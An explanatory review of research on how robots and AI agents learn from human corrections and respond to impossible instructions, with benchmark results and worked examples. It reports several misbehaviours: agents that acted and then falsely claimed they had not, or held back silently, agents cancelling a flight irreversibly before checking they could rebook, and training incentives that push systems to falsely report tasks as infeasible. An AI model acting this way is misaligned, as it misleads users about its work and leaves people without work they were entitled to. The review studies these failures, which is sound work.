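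Suppose the cart's policy does not brake and the supervisor orders 2 m/s², but the brake can deliver only 1 m/s². With a single brake, the cone is every braking level above its tip. If ε is 0.6, the cone starts at 1.2 m/s² and contains nothing that the brake can deliver. If ε is 0.2, it starts at 0.4 m/s² and includes full braking.

But a small ε eventually stops helping. If the policy already brakes at 0.9 m/s² and the supervisor orders 2 m/s² again, the new set starts at 1.12 m/s². The proof that CLIC converges on a correct action requires every set to contain at least one correct action. This condition fails when a supervisor keeps correcting a machine that is close to its limit.

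Li and colleagues tested CLIC on four simulated tasks, such as lifting an object with two arms. The table gives success rates averaged across the tasks. Diffusion Policy is a widely used method that copies individual actions.

| Corrections | CLIC, cone | CLIC, ball | Diffusion Policy | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 95% | 97% | 96% | 78% |
| With random noise | 91% | 94% | 34% | 17% |
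| Direction wrong by 45° | 88% | 96% | 30% | 28% |
| Small steps in the right direction | 93% | 0% | 2% | – |

The ball fails in the last row because a small step towards the right action produces a small ball, which usually excludes that action. The cone has no far edge, so it still includes the right action. A designer therefore has to know whether people are showing the action they want or only a step towards it.

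The corrections in these tests were wrong either at random or by a fixed angle from the right direction. Infeasible corrections are usually wrong in a consistent way, for example always too strong, and no experiment tested that kind of error. The simulated teacher also corrected the robot only when their actions differed noticeably. CLIC works better than RLIF when supervisors withhold corrections, because it does not treat the absence of a correction as approval. An unnecessary correction is still harmful, because it always rules out the action the robot took.

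### Updating beliefs about the goal

A learner that infers the person's goal can apply it in situations where nobody has corrected it. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe a common way to do this. The robot plans the path with the lowest cost θ·Φ, where Φ is a list of measurable features, such as height above the table, and θ is the weight of each. When someone pushes the arm, the system estimates the path they wanted by bending the planned path in the direction of the push. It then updates the weights:

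θ_new = θ − α(Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)),

where α sets the size of the update.

Suppose a robot carries a cup too high and a person pushes it down, which lowers the height feature from 10 to 8. With α = 0.1, the weight on height rises by 0.2. The robot then plans a lower path for the rest of the movement, without further pushes. The planner also respects the joint limits. If the person pushes towards a height the arm can't reach, the robot can still learn that lower is better and look for a low path it can follow.

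The size of the push affects the update, which causes trouble near the desired path. If the hand is 10 cm too high, lowering it by anything up to 20 cm brings it closer to the right height. If it is 1 cm too high, lowering it by more than 2 cm makes things worse. Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, therefore use only the direction. They assume that

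⟨−∇J, a⟩ > 0,

where J is the person's true cost and a is the correction. In other words, a small enough step in the direction of the correction would reduce the cost. Each correction rules out the weights for which this would be false, so the range of possible weights keeps shrinking. Jin and colleagues report more successes with fewer corrections than earlier methods in a user study with two games.

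Under this rule, orders to brake at 2 m/s² and at 5 m/s² have the same effect, so an exaggerated order does no harm. However, the rule assumes that the direction is right for the machine that receives it. A teacher breaks this assumption by directing a slow robot towards a gap it cannot jump when it should use the bridge.

### When the person misunderstands the machine

An infeasible order can come from a sensible goal and a mistaken belief about the machine. Suppose a supervisor orders full braking 1 m before the line, believing that the brake delivers 2 m/s², but the cart stops 1 m past the line. A learner that assumes the supervisor understands the brake will conclude that they wanted the cart to stop there, while one that accounts for the mistaken belief can work out that they wanted it to stop at the line.

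Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a way to estimate how a person thinks a machine moves. They assume that a person in state s chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q is roughly the total reward the person expects given those beliefs. The system watches people attempt tasks with known goals and searches for the beliefs that make their actions most likely.

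The system can then help with a new task without knowing its goal. It works out which state the person expects next and executes the action

a = argmin D(next state the person expects ‖ next state that a produces),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For example, suppose a supervisor thinks that moving a lever halfway brakes the cart at 1 m/s², when it really gives 0.5 m/s². When the supervisor moves the lever halfway, the system brakes fully. If they expect 2 m/s², no action produces the expected state, and full braking is the best the system can do. The estimated beliefs are still useful in that case for inferring the goal.

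A system cannot identify someone's beliefs from a single task, because it can explain every action by supposing that the person thinks any action leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals, or allow only beliefs in effects that some real action could produce. In one simulation, a virtual user thought that arrow keys set a point's velocity, when they actually set its acceleration. The method recovered this belief and helped the user move the point almost directly to the target instead of swinging around it.

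Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in varying order. People played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. With assistance, they succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, although the system was changing their commands.

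This is good evidence that the assistance helped, but weaker evidence about players' beliefs. The spacecraft flew 30% more slowly with assistance, which would make it easier to land whatever the player believed, and the study did not test assistance that only slowed it down. Reddy and colleagues also note that people may know the true dynamics but plan with a simplified version because it takes less effort. The method also assumes that beliefs stay fixed. A supervisor who has watched the cart overshoot twice will probably start braking earlier, and a system that keeps compensating for the old belief would stop the cart too soon.

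### When the learner misjudges the person's options

To interpret a correction, a learner also has to assume what else the person could have done. These options are the choice set. In the model used by Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, a person chooses option c from the set C with probability

P(c) = exp(β·u(c)) / Σ exp(β·u(c′)),

where the sum covers every option c′ in C, u is how much the person values an option, and β is how reliably they pick the best one.

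Suppose a person moves an arm to position 2, the furthest it can go. They may want it as far out as possible (utility x) or exactly at 2 (utility −|x − 2|). The learner considers these goals equally likely and uses β = 1. If it knows that the options were 0, 1 and 2, the person's choice has a probability of 66.5% under either goal, so the correction doesn't change the learner's beliefs. If it wrongly assumes that the options were 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the choice has a probability of 8.6% under "as far as possible" and 49.8% under "at 2". The learner's belief in "at 2" then rises to 49.8/(49.8 + 8.6), or about 85%. After three such corrections, it exceeds 99%.

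A different mistake can occur when the person doesn't know the arm's limit. Suppose they believe the options run from 0 to 4 and order position 4, but the arm stops at 2. Given those options, the order makes "as far as possible" about 90% likely. A learner that uses the same options but records only where the arm stopped will again assign 85% probability to "at 2". To infer a goal from an infeasible order, the learner therefore needs both the original command and the options the person thought they had.

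Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in small grid worlds, where a robot had to infer from a demonstrated path how much a person disliked lava and long routes. They measured regret, the reward the robot lost compared with a learner that knew the person's real options. Each row in the table covers 24 cases.

| Who has the best option | The learner's assumed set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
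| Both person and learner's set | Too small | 0.04 |
| Both person and learner's set | Too large | −0.04 |
| Both person and learner's set | Overlaps the real one | −0.001 |
| Only the learner's set | Too large | 0.23 |
| Only the learner's set | Overlaps the real one | 2.06 |

Most errors made no difference, and the median regret was zero in every row. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases of very high regret, the worst being 24.7. These happen when the person picks the best option available to them, but it is the worst option in the set the learner assumes they had. The learner then concludes that the person wants the opposite of what they want.

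Suppose, for example, that the person wants the arm as far out as possible but can choose only 0 or 1, so they choose 1. The learner thinks the options were 1, 2, 3 and 4. If it is deciding between "as far as possible" and "as near as possible", it will be about 95% sure of "as near as possible".

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a larger choice set when in doubt, because this makes the worst kind of error less likely. This may not help much, since the learner in the last example still assigns 88% probability to the wrong goal after adding 0 to its assumed options. Their simulations also drew most choice sets at random, whereas real people's options depend on where they stand, what they notice and what the controls allow.

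Errors are easier to catch when a person chooses something outside the set of options the learner assumed. That choice shows that the learner's assumptions are wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that it then fall back on a safe default policy.

### Corrections that no known goal explains

A learner can also fail because the person's goal is not among those it considers. This problem differs from having a policy class that excludes the teacher's behaviour. In one of Bobu and colleagues' examples, a person pushes the robot to turn a cup upright, but the only feature the robot considers is height above the table. The push also changes the height a little, so under the ordinary update rule the robot learns something about height that the person never intended to teach.

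Their remedy is to check whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change in the known features. They estimate

β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²)),

where u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the features equally, k is the number of joints and λ is how much the person dislikes effort. Suppose someone pushes with 10 N. If 9.8 N would have had the same effect on height, the difference between the squares is about 4. If 2 N would have been enough, it is 96, and β is about 24 times lower. A low β suggests that the person was trying to change something else. The system converts β into a probability that a known goal explains the push, and scales the update accordingly.

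In a test with 12 people and a real robot arm, participants corrected either the height of a cup or its angle. The method led to significantly lower regret than the ordinary rule when the robot lacked the relevant feature, and did equally well when the robot had it. Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the method. They did not rate the robot as significantly better at the task overall, which is understandable, because ignoring a correction doesn't teach the robot what the person wanted.

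The method can miss an unknown goal that resembles a known one. In a related experiment, people demonstrated how to keep a cup away from their bodies, a goal the robot could not represent. Some of their paths also avoided a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they were protecting the laptop. Demonstrating the task from several starting positions can distinguish the two goals.

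A low β can also result from another error about the choice set. The calculation of the smallest push assumes that the person could have pushed in any direction, but someone standing beside the arm may be unable to push straight down. Their correction would then look inexplicable even if its goal were familiar.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot that cannot explain a correction should stop and ask when it is working jointly with someone, but may dismiss the correction and carry on when it is assisting them. Dismissing an urgent correction is risky because a person who shoves the robot's arm aside may have seen a danger that its sensors missed, and such a correction is unlikely to fit any goal in the robot's model.

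## Telling the person that an instruction cannot be carried out

A robot that can't do what a person asked can substitute another action or tell the person that it can't. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) described an early system that tells the person, with a hospital robot assistant as the example. The user gives instructions in ordinary English, and the system translates them into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually be true. It then looks for a controller that satisfies all the instructions. If there is none, it shows the user which instructions conflict.

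The conflict may not be obvious. In an example from *Provably correct reactive control from natural language* (Lignos, Raman and colleagues), a robot must start in the central hall, always keep its camera on, never use the camera in restricted areas (which include the hall), and avoid the lounge. The rule about the lounge contributes to the conflict, though it seems irrelevant, because without it the robot could enter the lounge, where cameras are allowed, as it switched the camera on. The explanation therefore lists all four instructions.

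*Unsynthesizable Cores* (Raman and Kress-Gazit, 2014) shows how to leave irrelevant instructions out of the explanation. Its algorithm removes one requirement at a time and checks whether the task has become possible. If it has, that requirement is part of the conflict and goes back in; otherwise it stays out. A task can contain several conflicts, so a user who fixes one may find another.

Some instructions conflict only in certain circumstances. "Follow me" and "avoid the kitchen" are compatible until the user walks into the kitchen. For these cases, Lignos and colleagues built a game in which the user plays the robot and the software controls the surroundings. When the user tries to follow someone into the kitchen, the game blocks the move and displays the instruction that forbids it. The user can then drop that instruction or add an assumption that nobody will lead the robot into the kitchen.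 *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (2017) describes a robot that works out such assumptions itself and asks the user to approve them.

These explanations cover only logical conflicts. Lignos and colleagues note that their system can't explain failures caused by a vehicle's dynamics, so it couldn't tell a supervisor why a cart can't stop within 1 m.

### Refusing with a reason

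Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, list five questions for a robot to settle before it accepts an order:

- Does it know how to do this?
- Is it physically able to?
- Can it do it right now, given its other goals?
- Does the person have the authority to ask?
- Would it break any rule of conduct, such as avoiding harm?

In one demonstration, a small humanoid robot stands at the edge of a raised surface and a person orders it to walk forward. Its sonar detects nothing to stand on, so it refuses and gives that as the reason. The person repeats the order, and the robot replies that walking forward is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it. The robot accepts this as an exception to its safety rule and walks forward at the next order.

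The person could solve the problem because the robot had explained it. If the robot had silently chosen the nearest safe action, which was to stand still, the person might have thought it hadn't heard. But Briggs and Scheutz don't describe any check that the person was in a position to catch the robot. They also wrote the rules for generating explanations by hand, and had not yet systematically tested the system. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue that the phrasing of a refusal matters as well as the decision to refuse.

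### When to report and what to include

Reporting a problem and waiting for an answer takes time, so a cart that is 1 m from its line and moving at 2 m/s should brake fully and report afterwards. A report is unnecessary if the shortfall is harmless, for example if an arm takes slightly longer than requested to put down a cup.

When there is time, telling the person that an instruction cannot be carried out is sometimes better than silently doing something else. It is better if the nearest feasible action would defeat the instruction's purpose, as when the slow learner runs at the gap. It is also better if the instruction could serve several goals that call for different actions, as when a supervisor might care about either the line or the box just past it. Telling the person may also let them remove the obstacle, as the person who promised to catch the robot did.

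A useful report gives the limit that the order would exceed, the evidence, and a feasible alternative. For the cart, it might read: "Stopping at the line needs 2 m/s² of braking, and the brake delivers 1 m/s². The measured speed is 2 m/s, and the measured distance to the line is 1 m. Full braking will stop the cart 1 m past the line." A supervisor who can see that the line is really 3 m away can tell from the stated distance that there is a sensor fault, which a bare refusal would not have shown.

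The AI system should also report whether the limit is temporary, so the supervisor knows whether giving the order sooner would help next time.

### Robots given impossible instructions

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested how eight of these models respond to impossible instructions in simulation. They changed the instructions for 40 ordinary tasks to create 1,413 impossible ones. Some contradict themselves, some refer to missing objects, some misstate where objects are, and some require something physically impossible with objects that are present. Each model attempted every task from five starting positions, and the researchers compared each attempt with the same model's attempt at the original task.

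The models succeeded in 92% of attempts on average when given the original instructions on which the physically impossible requests were based. When given the impossible versions, they silently completed the original task instead 47% of the time, ranging from 16.5% for OpenVLA to 68.0% for its successor OpenVLA-OFT. The size of the robot's movements fell by only 13% on average.

The remaining attempts were not necessarily refusals. Hou and colleagues looked at cases from all four groups in which a model could do the original task but did not complete it after the instruction changed. The robot's hand still moved, on average, 59% to 74% as far towards the original object as it had before, depending on the model. They call this "failed persistence". A success rate alone can't show whether a robot stopped or kept trying and dropped the object.

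The team also tried prompting the models to check the instruction first and not act if something was wrong. With this prompt, the model π0-FAST completed the original task 20.8 percentage points less often when the instruction was impossible, but its success rate with valid instructions fell by 38.8 points. For OpenVLA, the drops were 5.4 and 20.2 points. The prompt seems to have disrupted both models generally, without making them better at recognising impossible tasks. Its effects on the other models were smaller or mixed.

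The test did not require the models to refuse verbally, so it shows how they respond to an impossible instruction but not whether they could explain the problem. Its physical conflicts concern what one can do with an object, so they don't test whether a model takes the limits of its motors into account.

### Searching for an object that is absent

A robot may have to explore before it can know that an instruction is impossible. In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent simulated robots through scans of real buildings to find an object in a particular room. In half of the instructions, a language model had replaced the named object with a plausible one that was not in the room, and an image-recognition model had checked that it was absent. A manual check of 5% of the pairs found errors in fewer than 2% of those checked.

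The robot has to report whether it found the object, and the main score rewards it for searching properly first. If it reaches the right room and gives the right answer, it earns

C · min(p/ℓ, ℓ/p),

where C is the share of the room's objects that it saw, p is the length of its search and ℓ is the length of a reference search. Otherwise it earns nothing. A robot that sees 80% of the objects but covers only half the reference distance earns 0.4, even if its answer is right. One that sees everything but travels twice the reference distance earns 0.5.

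The best system, ROAM, scored 6.1 out of 100. It uses a trained navigator to reach the room and a language model to direct the search. It reached the right room in 58.6% of episodes, and in 37.6% of episodes it also answered correctly. Once in the right room, it was correct 64% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. This version used GPT-3.5, an old language model. With the newer GPT-4o, the system was correct more often (41.4%) but scored only 5.6 because its searches were much longer. Current models may do better.

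Robots also gave up on feasible tasks. When ROAM wrongly reported an object as missing, the cause was failure to reach the right room in 55.7% of cases, trouble recognising the object in 31.0%, and a poor search in 13.3%. The robot should therefore report where it looked and what it saw. A user who asked for a cup from the kitchen can then spot the mistake if the attached pictures show a bathroom.

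Su and colleagues also found that simply adding a "not found" option to a trained navigator can make it quit too soon. Many search paths are reasonable, so copying examples gives the navigator no clear signal of when a search is complete.

### Software agents with missing tools

A software agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a program for making payments. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) created infeasible tasks for *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* by having three models solve existing tasks, then removing the tools that every successful run had used. This produced 1,036 tasks. Two people checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible with the remaining tools.

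The team told nine models to first judge whether each task was feasible and to stop if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued in 23.5% of cases and the small model Qwen3.5-9B in 73.9%. Depending on the model, continuing until the task failed used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) as stopping early.

When Qwen3.5-122B planned and GPT-OSS-120B carried out the plan, they wrongly continued in 2.6% of cases, compared with 57.8% and 24.3% when each worked alone. This is probably because a planner has to list the necessary tools before any work starts, which exposes the missing ones. However, this measure doesn't show how often the pair would abandon feasible tasks, since a system that stopped every time would score a perfect 0%.

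Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, measure both errors with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong, such as a missing tool, a contradiction or an unexpected risk. In that case the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. The team tested 17 models:

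| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both tasks in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 got the same share of pairs right but made different errors. Opus was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting. The study dates from May 2026, so newer models may score higher.

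Models did best when tools were missing, getting 67% of pairs right on average. They got only 33% right when the instructions contradicted each other and 28% when pieces of evidence conflicted. They seem better at detecting that they lack the means to do something than that the request doesn't make sense.

The timing of the report also matters. In one task, the user asks the agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Several models cancelled the flight, then couldn't make the new booking. Their reports were accurate but came too late to help, because the user no longer had a flight. The models should have checked that they could make the new booking before doing anything irreversible.

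### Obedience and inferred preferences

A machine that can decline impossible orders may also decline orders that it could carry out, because it thinks it knows better. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analyse when this helps the person. In their model, the person knows what they value but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot learns the person's preferences from the orders, and at each step it either obeys or does something else. The probability that the person orders action a is proportional to

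exp(Q(a)/β),

where Q(a) is the action's value to them. A larger β means more mistakes (the reverse of how the choice-set model used β).

Suppose a robot can bring the left box, worth 1 to the person, or the right box, worth 0. With β = 1, the person asks for the left box 73% of the time, so an obedient robot gets 0.73 on average. A robot that has learned the preference always brings the left box and gets 1, but it disobeys 27% of orders. Milli and colleagues call this gain of 0.27 the robot's autonomy advantage. They prove that the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that it obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake.

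The proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is correct. Suppose the left box has become damp and is now worth 0, while the right one is worth 1. A robot whose model doesn't include dampness keeps bringing the left box and earns 0, while an obedient robot still earns 0.73. In simulations, robots whose models left out things the person cared about were too disobedient, and sometimes did worse than obedient robots. Robots whose models included irrelevant concerns were more obedient than necessary but still did better than obedient robots. Including too many possible concerns is therefore safer than including too few.

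Milli and colleagues also give the robot a way to detect a bad model. Any single order is usually the best choice under some set of preferences, so a robot that sees only that order and infers the preferences that best explain it should nearly always agree with it. Their robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have agreed with each one taken alone. If it often disagrees, its model probably leaves something out, so it stays obedient. In simulation, this robot did better than one without the check when its model was incomplete, and just as well when its model was complete.

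In this model, the robot can carry out every order and can't talk to the person. When a robot can't carry out an order, it has to choose between telling the person and acting on its guess about what they want. Telling the person lets them correct a wrong guess before it causes harm. But the danger of an incomplete model probably applies to judgements of feasibility too. For example, a cart that still uses the braking figure from before its brakes were replaced will reject stops it could now make.

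### Contesting a claim of infeasibility

Even a fairly accurate machine can refuse mostly feasible orders if infeasible ones are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 orders are infeasible, and a machine refuses 80% of these and 10% of the feasible ones. It correctly refuses 40 orders and wrongly refuses 95, so 70% of its refusals are mistaken. If half of the orders were infeasible, as in a balanced benchmark, only 11% of the same machine's refusals would be mistaken.

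Training can encourage an AI system to report that a task is infeasible when it is only difficult. Suppose a learner gets 1 point for success, −1 for failure and 0 for reporting that a task is infeasible. It will learn to make that report whenever its chance of success is below 50%, even if the person would accept a one-in-three chance. Designers can discourage this by penalising false reports, but only if they can identify them.

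A log helps if it includes the original order, what the machine did, the reason it gave, and the sensor readings and limits behind that reason. The stated reason alone isn't enough, because the machine's account may be false. In Liu and colleagues' test, the agent acted and then claimed that it hadn't in 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which it should have held back. The team found most of these cases by comparing the agents' statements with a record of their tool calls. In another 17.8% of runs, the agent held back without saying so, leaving the user to guess whether the task was done.

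Someone can also test a claim of infeasibility by replaying the order in a simulator from the logged state. The simulator should use limits that were measured separately, because if the machine's braking figure is wrong, a simulator that uses it will repeat the error. If the simulated cart stops in time, someone should measure the real brake.

When an ordinary motion planner fails to find a path, it may have missed one. The planner in *Failure Explanation in Privacy-Sensitive Contexts*, by Li, Siva and colleagues, can prove that no path exists and show the user the region that separates the robot from its goal. The proof holds only if the map is accurate, but a user who sees that the barrier is a door can check whether it is still closed.

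People can check software agents in a similar way. Reviewers in Cheng and colleagues' study checked whether any remaining tool could do the job, and found one for 15 of the 283 tasks that the automatic method had labelled impossible. A user could do the same with a list of the tools that an agent considered.

Whether the person should be able to override a refusal depends on the reason for it. If the machine refuses because an action is unsafe, the person may have information or authority that changes the answer, although if the person promises to catch the machine, it should verify that promise when it can. If the action is physically impossible, an override won't help, but a slow trial in a clear space can show whether the machine is right. None of these studies tested whether logs and independent checks help people overturn mistaken refusals. An operator could start by regularly reviewing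 a sample of refusals to see how often they are wrong and which limits need updating.
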